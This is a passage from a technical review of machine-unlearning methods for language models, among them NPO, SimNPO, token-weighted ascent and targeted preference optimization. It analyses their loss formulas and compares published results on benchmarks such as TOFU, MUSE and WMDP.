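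Zhang and colleagues reported each method at the epoch with its highest forget quality, which a developer without a retrained model could not identify. This choice probably helped the competing methods more than it helped NPO, because gradient ascent peaked only briefly, whereas NPO's forget quality rose for several epochs and then plateaued. They also computed the scores on at most 300 questions. The 10% task has 400, so this cap makes the test slightly more lenient, allowing a gap of about 0.11 instead of 0.10.

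In the sample answers, the model unlearned with NPO and a retain loss replied to a question about a forgotten author with a fluent sentence that followed the template of the true answer but had the wrong facts. It still answered questions about other subjects correctly. This is close to how the retrained model should behave, since it has learned how TOFU answers sound but not the facts about this author. Models trained with ascent produced gibberish, and those trained with "I don't know" or DPO sometimes declined to answer commonsense questions. A few samples can't establish how often NPO's answers are this good, and later tests of written answers were much less favourable.

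### The weight on the retain loss

Zhang and colleagues used NPO as the forget loss on the 10% task and varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5. Model utility rose steadily with the weight, as expected. Forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, which surprised them, but fell between 2 and 5.

They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence templates and grammar, which the forget and retain sets share, while NPO removes the particular facts. Together, the two losses would produce the well-formed wrong answers that a retrained model would give. Too much weight on the retain loss would make NPO's share of the update too small. The data also fit a simpler explanation. Forget quality also falls when a model forgets too much, and NPO alone may do so on this task. Any restraint would then improve the score up to a point.

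A larger retain weight also let NPO handle larger forget sets. Zhang and colleagues extended TOFU beyond its original limit of forgetting 10% of the data. At 20% and 30%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method whose forget quality exceeded 0.05, the threshold for passing the test. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001, which fails the test but was far better than any other method's. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought it above 0.05, with a model utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same on the 90% task.

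These last results need careful interpretation. Measuring forget quality requires paraphrases and wrong answers, which TOFU supplies for only part of its data, so Zhang and colleagues always measured it on the standard 10% forget set. On the 90% task, they therefore tested forgetting on only 20 of the 180 authors to be forgotten. Forgetting 90% also leaves only 400 questions in the retain set, the same 400 that TOFU uses to measure retained knowledge, so the retain loss trained the model directly on part of its utility test. The questions about real authors and world facts don't have this problem. The model can't have done very badly on them either, since model utility is a harmonic mean and a very low score on any part would have pulled it down.

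### Later tests

These results come from experiments that NPO's inventors ran in 2024, when the method was new. Later tests confirm that NPO avoids the worst of gradient ascent's collapse, but they qualify the other results.

The most favourable result comes from Fan and colleagues' paper introducing SimNPO. On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO had a forget quality of 0.29 and a model utility of 0.55. GradDiff had almost the same utility, 0.54, but a forget quality of only $3.7 \times 10^{-15}$. NPO's remaining damage was uneven. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-L) was 0.91 for real authors and 0.85 for world facts, but only 0.44 for the invented authors it was supposed to remember. Those authors most closely resemble the forget set in subject and phrasing, so damage through shared features should appear there. NPO reduces the gradient on answers the model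 has already forgotten, but does nothing to separate them from similar answers it should keep.

Wang and colleagues obtained much lower forget quality with NPO and a KL retain loss on Llama-2-7B. Their p-values, converted from a logarithmic scale, were about $5 \times 10^{-5}$ on the 5% task and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ on the 10% task, far below the threshold. Utility fell from 0.63 to 0.53 and 0.51, respectively. They departed from the original set-up by training for five epochs instead of ten, using the KL term instead of cross-entropy, and changing $\beta$ to 0.5, at which an answer's weight drops to about 0.01 once its log-probability has fallen by 10. Their results show that passing the test depends on the settings as well as the loss, but they don't refute the earlier results.

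The earlier success depended heavily on the retain loss. Without it, NPO reduced model utility on TOFU's 5% task from 0.76 to 0.11 in experiments for *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. On MUSE, whose forget sets are real documents and contain far more text than TOFU's, NPO alone left retain-set KnowMem at zero on both News and Books, the same result as gradient ascent. The drift theorem does not rule out such an outcome, since it limits only how fast the forget examples' logits move.

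With cross-entropy on the retain set, NPO lowered retain-set KnowMem from 54.6 to 42.4 on News and from 69.4 to 10.6 on Books. On the forget set, the News model could no longer reproduce any of the articles' wording (VerbMem of 0, against 19.8 for the retrained model), but it still answered questions about them much better than the retrained model did (KnowMem of 45.0, against 31.7).

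## SimNPO and the case against the reference model

NPO measures forgetting by comparing an answer's current probability with its probability before unlearning. This comparison doesn't show how far the probability still has to fall. In the paper that introduced SimNPO (NeurIPS 2025), Fan and colleagues call this problem "reference model bias" and remove the reference model from the loss.

### Two objections to NPO's weight

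NPO gives every answer a starting weight of 1. Fan and colleagues object that it therefore begins as plain gradient ascent, regardless of how hard each answer is to forget. On TOFU's 5% task, the weights varied widely during the first epoch, but most were still close to 1. NPO also lost more model utility than SimNPO in the early epochs.

They also object that NPO gives too much weight to answers that need no unlearning and too little to memorised ones. Suppose a retrained model would give two 20-token answers an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, or −30 in total. The reference model has memorised one of them (−0.1 per token, −2 in total) and barely learned the other, which is already at −30. NPO starts by giving both a weight of 1, although it doesn't need to lower the probability of the barely learned answer. The memorised answer's log-probability has to fall by 28, and with $\beta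 = 0.1$ its weight has dropped to 0.11 by the time it reaches −30.

Fan and colleagues explain this a little differently, arguing that a high probability under the reference model makes the weight of a memorised answer smaller. But the weights are equal at the start, and they stay equal for answers whose log-likelihoods have fallen by the same amount. The problem is that a memorised answer's log-likelihood has further to fall, and the weight does not adjust for this.

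The SimNPO paper tested the effect of memorisation by splitting TOFU's 5% forget set in half, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on the retain set and one of the halves, then unlearning both halves together. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.47 on the half the model had not trained on but 0.00 on the half it had memorised. SimNPO reached 0.70 on both. Model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.49 after NPO and to 0.57 after SimNPO. This is good evidence for the objection to the reference model, because the halves came from the same distribution and differed mainly in whether the model had trained on them. However, the contrast is sharper than in the usual TOFU task, where the model has trained on the whole forget set.

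### Whether NPO neglects short answers

Fan and colleagues also use an answer's length as a sign of how hard it is to forget. Research on preference training had found that reference models tend to produce long answers of lower quality, so they expected long answers to be easier to forget. On the 5% task, NPO had a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

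Both p-values are far above the 0.05 threshold, and the difference between them is small. With 100 questions in each half, the test's standard approximation gives largest gaps of about 0.11 and 0.09 between the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, a difference of about two questions in a hundred.

NPO's formula doesn't clearly favour long answers either. The weight depends on the answer's total log-likelihood, which falls more slowly when there are fewer tokens. Once every token has lost half its probability, a 10-token answer's log-likelihood has fallen by 6.9 and a 100-token answer's by 69. With $\beta = 0.1$, their weights are 0.67 and 0.002, so the short answer keeps its weight for much longer. But the gradient of a long answer's log-likelihood is a sum over more tokens, so the long answer gets a larger update while the weights are still equal.

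An appendix by Fan and colleagues combines these two effects. Let $m$ be the average log-probability per token. They assume that the reference model gives the answer a probability close to 1 and that the gradient of $m$ has about the same size for every answer. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} \approx -2|y|\, e^{\beta |y| m} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t(\epsilon) \approx \frac{(1/\epsilon)^{\beta|y|} - 1}{2\beta |y|^2}$$

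where $t(\epsilon)$ is the training time needed to bring the typical token probability down from 1 to $\epsilon$. When $\beta|y|$ is small, this time is roughly proportional to $1/|y|$, and they conclude that NPO forgets long answers faster than short ones.

At common settings, $\beta|y|$ is not small. The table applies their formula with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$.

| Answer length in tokens | Time to halve the token probabilities (10 tokens = 1) |
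|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10 |

Longer answers are faster to forget only up to about 23 tokens. Beyond that, the shrinking weight more than offsets the larger gradient, and a 100-token answer takes ten times as long to forget as a 10-token one. With $\beta = 0.05$, the turning point is at about 46 tokens. So NPO treats answers of different lengths unequally, but which ones it forgets more slowly depends on $\beta$ and on how far their probability has to fall. The measured difference between the two halves of TOFU may also have another cause, since short answers often consist mostly of the fact itself, while long ones contain more template wording.

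### The SimNPO loss and its gradient

The simplest way to remove the reference model would be to set $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to zero in NPO's weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. The weight would then always be 2, so NPO would reduce to gradient ascent, with nothing to slow it down as the model forgets.

Fan and colleagues needed another standard for deciding when to slow down, and took one from simple preference optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO that works without a reference model. It replaces the log-ratio $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with the average log-probability per token, $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta$. The same substitution in the NPO loss gives

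$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

where $\gamma \geq 0$ is a margin, normally set to zero. Like the NPO loss, this one can't fall below zero. Its gradient for $\gamma = 0$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\,w'\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big], \qquad w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2s}{1+s}, \qquad s = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}$$

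The gradient weight has two parts. The fraction with $s$ is close to 1 while the answer's tokens are very likely, and it shrinks as they become unlikely. The factor $1/|y|$ turns the sum over tokens into an average, so a long answer no longer gets a larger update merely because it has more tokens.

With $\beta = 2.5$ and an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, $s$ is 0.78 and the fraction is 0.88. The weight is therefore 0.088 for a 10-token answer and 0.0088 for a 100-token answer. NPO would start with a weight of 1 for both.

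With the same $\beta$, SimNPO initially gives the memorised answer of the two earlier 20-token answers a weight of 0.044 and the barely learned one a weight of 0.0023, a ratio of 19 to 1. When the memorised answer's average log-probability falls to that of the barely learned one, its weight is also 0.0023. This behaviour is an advantage in the experiment with the two halves of the forget set.

However, an answer's current probability is also an imperfect guide to how much the model still has to forget. The answer to a question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, for instance, should stay fairly likely. If a retrained model gave each token of such an answer a probability of 0.6, the fraction in SimNPO's weight would still be 0.44 when the model being trained reached that probability, and training would keep pushing the answer down. Like NPO, SimNPO doesn't use the retrained model's probabilities.

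A larger margin $\gamma$ keeps the weight high for longer during unlearning. With $\gamma = 0$, the fraction equals 1 only when the model is certain of every token, whereas with a positive margin it equals 1 when the typical token probability is $e^{-\gamma/\beta}$. For $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 2.5$, that probability is 0.45, at which the fraction without a margin would be 0.24. On TOFU's 5% task, Fan and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ at a fixed $\beta$ reduced model utility, and that forget quality fell towards zero when $\gamma$ was too large or $\beta$ too small. A margin of zero gave the best balance at every $\beta$ they tried.

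### How much of the change comes from the reference model

SimNPO can be rewritten as a form of NPO. Setting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to 1 for every forget-set answer, replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/|y|$ and dividing each answer's loss by its length turns the NPO loss into exactly the SimNPO loss with no margin. SimNPO therefore compares the model with an imaginary reference model that has memorised every forget-set answer perfectly.

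On the standard TOFU task, the actual reference model is close to this imaginary one. It gives the retained answers an average probability of 0.99 per token, and it was trained on the forget set in the same way. Removing it therefore changes the loss very little, so most of the difference between the two methods must come from dividing by length, the new values of $\beta$ and the balance with the retain loss.

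An ablation by Fan and colleagues supports this. As $\beta$ approaches zero, SimNPO with its retain loss becomes GradDiff with the loss on each forget-set answer divided by the answer's length. This weighted GradDiff had much better forget quality than ordinary GradDiff on the 5% task, although neither uses a reference model. SimNPO did better still, so the fading weight also helps.

The same reasoning applies to the objection about NPO's first steps. At a token probability of 0.99, SimNPO's fraction is about 0.99, so SimNPO also starts as gradient ascent, but with each answer's contribution divided by its length. It is gentler at the start mainly because the forget loss is smaller relative to the retain loss.

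The size of this shift depends on the retain weight $\lambda$. Fan and colleagues searched values from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO and from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO. For a 40-token answer and $\lambda = 0.15$, SimNPO's retain weight is about six times the initial weight on the ascent step. In NPO with $\lambda = 1$, the two are equal. Zhang and colleagues had found that increasing the retain weight up to 2, above the range Fan and colleagues searched for NPO, improved both of NPO's scores on the 10% task. A stronger retain loss might therefore have closed part of the gap between NPO and SimNPO.

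### The Markov-chain experiment

TOFU doesn't allow much control over how hard each answer is to forget, so Fan and colleagues also built an artificial language with ten symbols. Each text was a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Retained sequences moved mostly among the symbols 1, 2 and 3, one group of forget sequences mostly among 4, 5 and 6, and another mostly among 7, 8 and 9. Each step had a total probability of 0.2 of leading outside the group's three symbols.

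They generated 10,000 retained sequences and 5,000 in each forget group, and trained a small four-layer GPT-2 model on 80% of them. Then they ran 50 steps of NPO or SimNPO on the forget sequences. Because they knew the true transition probabilities, they could measure the KL divergence between those and the model's predictions. A large divergence on the forget groups meant successful forgetting, and a small one on the retained sequences meant little damage.

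In one version, the first forget group had sequences of 20 symbols and the second had sequences of 5. To match the retrained model's divergence of 0.44 on the short sequences, NPO had to damage the retained sequences more than SimNPO did. SimNPO's trade-off between forgetting and retention was similar for both lengths. In the other version, all sequences had 20 symbols, but the model had never trained on the second forget group. For the same damage to the retained sequences, NPO left a wider gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did.

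The second version tests the reference model more directly than ordinary TOFU does, because the reference model assigns very different probabilities to the two groups. SimNPO also had the practical advantage of using the same $\beta$ of 4 in both versions, while the best $\beta$ for NPO was 0.2 in one and 1.0 in the other. But the unlearning steps used only forget sequences, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare when a retain loss repairs part of the damage.

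### Results on TOFU and MUSE

The main TOFU experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat. The reference and retrained models both have a utility of 0.62.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% task | Model utility, 5% task | Forget quality, 10% task | Model utility, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
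| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The methods with a fading weight, NPO and SimNPO, easily pass the forget-quality test on both tasks, while those without one, GA and GradDiff, fail it by many orders of magnitude. By comparison, SimNPO's lead over NPO on the 5% task is small, though the p-values make it look larger. With 200 questions, NPO's p-value of 0.79 and SimNPO's of 0.99 correspond to largest gaps of roughly 0.065 and 0.045, a difference of about four questions. Their utilities differ by only 0.01.

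On the 10% task, SimNPO has the same utility as the reference model, even though it does much worse on the remaining invented authors. For those authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-L) fell from 0.98 to 0.54, and the probability of the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Utility stayed level because probabilities and truth ratios for real authors and world facts rose. NPO did worse on both measures, with the probability of the correct answers falling to 0.46. SimNPO therefore preserves material close to the forget set better than NPO does, but it still loses much of the wording.

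Sample answers support the same conclusion. NPO sometimes repeated a statement over and over or inserted stray German words such as "Hinweis", and some of its answers still contained the fact it was supposed to forget. SimNPO's answers were mostly fluent and wrong, as a retrained model's would be. But both models repeated the word "running" when asked for examples of one author's style.

On MUSE, the differences are larger. The table lists all four scores for News and the retain-set score for Books.

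| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem, forget set | News: PrivLeak | News: KnowMem, retain set | Books: KnowMem, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| GA | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.3 | 108.1 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

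On News, SimNPO removed more knowledge of the articles than NPO and kept slightly more of its other knowledge, but it still scored well above the retrained model on forget-set questions. Its PrivLeak of 72.9 means an outsider could still tell that the articles had been in the training data. When Fan and colleagues unlearned several parts of News in sequence, SimNPO stayed ahead of NPO on both KnowMem scores.

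SimNPO's clearest gain over NPO is on Books, where its retain-set score is twice as high. On the forget set, however, it scored zero for both VerbMem and KnowMem, while the retrained model scored 14.3 and 28.9, so SimNPO removed too much. Fan and colleagues report a PrivLeak of −19.8 in their table and −31.2 in the text, both well outside the accepted range.

The MUSE comparison somewhat favours SimNPO because Fan and colleagues searched for good values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ for SimNPO but used the benchmark's own settings for the other methods. On TOFU, they tuned both SimNPO and NPO, and gave NPO up to 20 epochs on the 5% task, compared with 10 for SimNPO.

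SimNPO also keeps more general knowledge than NPO on WMDP, but still loses a lot. Both methods lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 65% to 26%. MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 48% with SimNPO and to 44% with NPO. RMU kept MMLU at 57%, but lowered biosecurity accuracy only to 32%. In a separate comparison by Gu and colleagues, MMLU fell from 58.5% to 49.5% with SimNPO, 43.7% with NPO and 42.6% with GradDiff. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO still works by moving away from the original model, which inevitably reduces utility to some degree.

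### A test on facts from pretraining

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) report a much less favourable result in *Unlearning That Lasts*, where they propose their own bounded loss. They wrote a dataset called Less Prominent Facts (LPF), with 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions about history. The forget questions cover five topics that models learn about in pretraining, such as the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster, and most answers are a name, a date or a place.

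They asked each forget question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after some unrelated questions with their answers. If the model answered any version correctly, they counted the fact as remembered. To measure general usefulness, they had another language model score the replies of the unlearned and original models to everyday instructions. A win rate of 0.5 means the replies are equally good. They ran a similar test on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, and tried to make the models forget ten of them.

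| Data and model | Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPF, Llama-3.2-3B | Before unlearning | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| | GradDiff | 2.0 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 0.22 |
| | NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| | SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, Phi-3 Mini | Before unlearning | 78.6 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 0.50 |
| | GradDiff | 22.1 | 40.4 | 61.6 | 0.42 |
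| | NPO | 50.4 | 38.0 | 62.8 | 0.48 |
| | SimNPO | 42.7 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 0.47 |

On LPF, SimNPO forgot less than NPO and did more harm to the model's writing, even with a retain loss. Its LPF win rate was also very low with two other models, only 0.06 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, showed almost none of the damage to Llama-3.2-3B. These results don't directly contradict those on TOFU, because TOFU's model utility doesn't measure how well a model follows open-ended instructions.

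Singh and colleagues blame the missing reference model, arguing that SimNPO often drifts because it has no term to limit how far it moves from the original model. But NPO's reference model doesn't provide such a limit for everyday instructions either, since it enters the loss only through the forget-set answers. GradDiff also has no reference model, yet it had a higher win rate than SimNPO on LPF. On RWKU, SimNPO and NPO were almost level.

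Experiments by Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, also suggest that the retain loss matters more than the reference model. They trained OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B to forget claims from scientific papers. Without a retain loss, both NPO and SimNPO noticeably reduced OLMo's MMLU score and Llama's score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Adding a retain loss to either method largely preserved the general scores, with some exceptions. For example, Llama's MMLU score fell from 64.8% to 47.3% when NPO with a retain loss removed medical claims.

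The retain loss may itself have caused much of the damage on LPF. It was cross-entropy on answers a few words long, which can teach a model to reply briefly to everything. When Singh and colleagues gave GradDiff's retain loss a weight of 0.98, forget accuracy fell only from 76% to 67%, but the model's win rate was just 0.18. The forget loss removed so little that it can hardly have caused such a large drop in win rate. Accuracy on the retain questions used in training rose from 53% to 84%, so the model was learning those short answers. In SimNPO runs with different retain weights, accuracy on these questions reached 70% to 82%.

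The replies fit this explanation. When asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of *The Shining*, the original model wrote an elaborate joke, the SimNPO model gave one plain sentence, and the NPO model only repeated the title. With Phi-3 Mini, SimNPO's win rate was 0.06 on LPF but 0.47 on RWKU, where the training texts were whole paragraphs. The two experiments also used different learning rates and loss weights, so text length may not be the only cause. Running SimNPO on LPF with a KL retain loss, or with longer retain answers, would help separate the explanations.

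SimNPO's formula probably explains its weak forgetting on LPF. The original Llama model gave the LPF answers an average log-probability of −1.78 per token, because it knew the facts without having memorised the exact wording. With $\beta = 2.5$, the fraction in SimNPO's weight is then only 0.02 at the start, compared with 0.99 for a memorised TOFU answer. NPO starts with a weight of 1 in both cases. Singh and colleagues also gave SimNPO's forget loss an eighth of the weight of its retain loss, which weakened the forgetting updates further. In a version of the test without training paraphrases, a higher learning rate brought SimNPO's forget accuracy down to 8%. The method can therefore forget these facts, but settings that suit memorised text may be far too weak for knowledge from pretraining.

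## Token weights and bounded losses

Many forget losses scale the gradient-ascent update by a weight $w$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the logit of a target token with probability $p$ by $\eta w(1-p)$. The behavior of $w$ as $p$ approaches zero matters most. Under plain ascent, $w$ stays at 1. In NPO and SimNPO it shrinks toward zero, but all tokens in an answer share the same weight.

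Newer methods give every token its own weight, restrict forgetting to selected words, or replace ascent with a bounded loss. The table compares them for a single target token, where $z$ is the token's logit, the subscript "ref" marks values from the reference model, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all tokens are equally likely. The Jensen–Shannon loss trains the model to refuse, and $q$ is the probability of the refusal token at the same position.

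| Method | Forget loss | Gradient on the target's logit | Limit as $p \to 0$ | What it needs besides the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 1 | nothing |
| Weighted GA | $p^{\alpha}/\alpha$ | $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$ | 0 | nothing |
| Token-wise NPO | $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}\big)$ | $\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}(1-p)$ | 0 | reference model |
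| Logit preference loss | $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta(z-z_{\mathrm{ref}})}\big)$ | $2\sigma\big(\beta(z-z_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$ | 0, if $z$ itself falls | reference model, choice of words to forget |
| Smoothed GA | $c\log p$, plus terms for harmless examples | $c(1-p)$ | $c$ | harmless examples for each forget example |
| Clamped entropy | $\max(0,\ \tau\log V-H)$ | $p(\log p+H)$, or 0 once $H\geq\tau\log V$ | 0 | threshold $\tau$ |
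| Jensen–Shannon loss | distance from a refusal | $\frac{1}{2}\,p\,q\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ | 0 | text of the refusal |

### A weight for every token

Wang and colleagues used the G-effect to show that NPO often gives large weights to the wrong examples. They suspected that the problem came more from applying one weight to a whole answer than from the formula. An answer contains both facts and ordinary grammar, and the model may forget some of its tokens long before others.

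Their simplest remedy, weighted GA, multiplies each token's ascent gradient by $p^\alpha$. This counteracts the factor $1/p$ that they blame for excessive unlearning. The loss they write down is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\sum_t p_t^{\alpha}\,\log p_t\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the answer's token at position $t$, and the factor $p_t^{\alpha}$ counts as a fixed weight when computing the gradient. The result is the same as minimising $p_t^\alpha/\alpha$, which can't fall below zero. Differentiating the weight as well would produce a different method. With $\alpha = 5$, the gradient would change sign at $p = e^{-1/5}$, about 0.82, and training would pull every token towards that probability.

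Wang and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ on TOFU's 1% and 5% tasks. A token's weight is then 0.59 at a probability of 0.9, 0.03 at 0.5 and 0.00001 at 0.1. The gradient on the target's logit never exceeds 0.067, whereas under plain ascent it approaches 1. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as a form of early stopping applied to each token separately.

Token-wise NPO calculates NPO's weight for each token from that token's own probability. With $\beta = 4$, the value Wang and colleagues chose, the weight of "historical" in the four-word example is almost zero once the word's probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.01. Weighted token-wise NPO also multiplies this weight by $p^\alpha$.

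Token-wise NPO and weighted GA treat text that the model has not memorised very differently. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.05, token-wise NPO starts with a weight of 1, while weighted GA with $\alpha = 5$ starts with 0.0000003. At that setting, Llama would barely begin to forget the facts in LPF under weighted GA, because it gives their answers an average probability of about 0.17 per token. A much smaller $\alpha$ would solve this. In the G-effect measurements, $\alpha = 0.1$ was enough for the gain in forgetting to exceed the damage to other data.

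Wang and colleagues ran their own comparison on TOFU, adding a KL retain loss to every method. They measured extraction strength, which should be low on forget-set answers and high on retained answers. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task.

| Method | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forget set | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
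| GA | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted GA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Both token-level methods made the model forget more of the wording than NPO did and preserved far more of the retained answers. The advantage was also large on the 10% task, where extraction strength on retained answers was 0.66 for weighted GA, 0.45 for token-wise NPO and 0.13 for NPO.

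However, no method passed the forget-quality test on the 5% task, and token-wise NPO scored exactly as badly as the model before unlearning. Training may have pushed the model past the retrained one, as happens under gradient ascent, so that it assigns too little probability to the true answers. Wang and colleagues call this case abnormal and say they aim to remove as much knowledge as possible, not to match the retrained model. With Phi-1.5 on the same task, weighted GA passed, with a forget quality of 0.27 against 0.0004 for NPO. Wang and colleagues recommend weighted GA as the default because it has only one setting to tune, but they still consider a retain loss necessary.

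The largest weights don't reliably fall on the tokens that state facts. In an answer about an invented author who had won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", token-wise NPO gave small weights to pieces of "illustrious" and "Irwin" and a fairly large one to "his". The formula may explain this, because it lowers a token's weight as the token's probability falls. The largest weights therefore end up on tokens that remain predictable, many of which are grammatical words.

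### Choosing the words that carry the fact

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* selects the words before training begins. In the following sentence, the words in bold carry the fact, and the rest is the author's name and ordinary grammar:

> Takashi Nakamura's parents are a **mechanic** and a **florist**.

The researchers tried two ways of finding such words. One masks each word of the answer in turn and uses DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill gaps, to predict it from the question and the remaining words. Words that DistilBERT predicts correctly count as general, and the rest count as unwanted. Because this method tests predictability, it may label an unusual turn of phrase as unwanted and an easily guessed fact as general.

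The other way is to ask ChatGPT for the words that directly answer the question. Its instructions exclude the author's name unless the question asks for it, and words such as "father" and "mother" when the question is about the parents' occupations. Across three runs on TOFU's 1% forget set, the pairwise overlap between lists was 87% to 91% (shared words divided by words in either list). In the TOFU tests, selecting words with ChatGPT led to better forget quality than selecting them with DistilBERT.

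When the researchers applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the prediction loss on the general words also rose, even though the forget loss excluded them. The researchers therefore added a preservation loss, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the general words in the forget-set answers.

They also replaced NPO with a loss on the logits of the unwanted words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LPL}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i}(z_i - z_i^{\mathrm{ref}})\right)\right)\right]$$

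where $\hat y$ is the list of unwanted tokens. Together with the preservation loss, this forms targeted preference optimization (TPO).

If logits could move freely, this loss would avoid the squeezing effect, because it does not change the alternatives' logits. The alternatives would share the freed probability in their old proportions. If the probability of "historical" fell to 0.01, those of "literary", "crime" and "romantic" would rise to about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10, and further steps would hardly change them.

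Subtracting the same amount from every logit also reduces the loss, without changing any probability. The preservation loss is unaffected by this shift because it depends only on probabilities. The models did forget in the TOFU experiments, so training did not reduce the loss through this shift alone.

The developers ran these tests themselves on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, which had a utility of 0.76 before unlearning. They used cross-entropy as the retain loss.

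| Method | Forget quality, whole answer | Forget quality, selected words | Utility, whole answer | Utility, selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| TPO | – | 0.96 | – | 0.67 |
| GradDiff | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| TPO with retain loss | – | 0.80 | – | 0.70 |

Selecting words helped NPO only a little when there was no retain loss. Most of TPO's gain came from its two losses. The effect of selection varied between models. With Llama-3.2-3B, selecting words raised the forget quality of NPO with a retain loss from 0.22 to 0.71 but lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.44. The developers tuned $\beta$ for TPO but left NPO's at 0.1, which may have widened the gap between the two methods.

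On MUSE, TPO's advantage was smaller. A single forget-set document in Books has about 175,000 words, too long for ChatGPT, so DistilBERT selected the words. Without a retain loss, TPO reduced retain-set KnowMem to zero on both News and Books, as NPO did. With a retain loss, TPO scored 40.2 on Books, well above NPO's 10.6. On News, it scored 43.7, close to NPO's 42.4, but retained more of the articles' facts, with a forget-set KnowMem of 54.7 against 45.0. Its PrivLeak on News was much better, at −6.1 compared with 109.6.

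Word selection also depends on identifying the words that contain the unwanted information. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* acknowledges that this may fail for hazardous knowledge of the kind WMDP tests, which is spread across many texts and not tied to particular names or dates.

### Smoothed ascent is still unbounded

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* is named after label smoothing, which moves part of a training label from the correct class to the others. Smoothed GA treats one forget example and $K-1$ harmless "normal" examples as the classes, and spreads the label over them rather than over the vocabulary.

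For TOFU, the researchers used a text-embedding model to choose the retained questions most similar to each forget-set question. If none was similar enough, they used a safe reply such as "I don't know". For MUSE and a Harry Potter task, they used GPT-4o-mini to generate harmless text on related subjects.

The smoothing rate $r$ sets the balance, and the coefficient on the ascent term is

$$c = 1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,r$$

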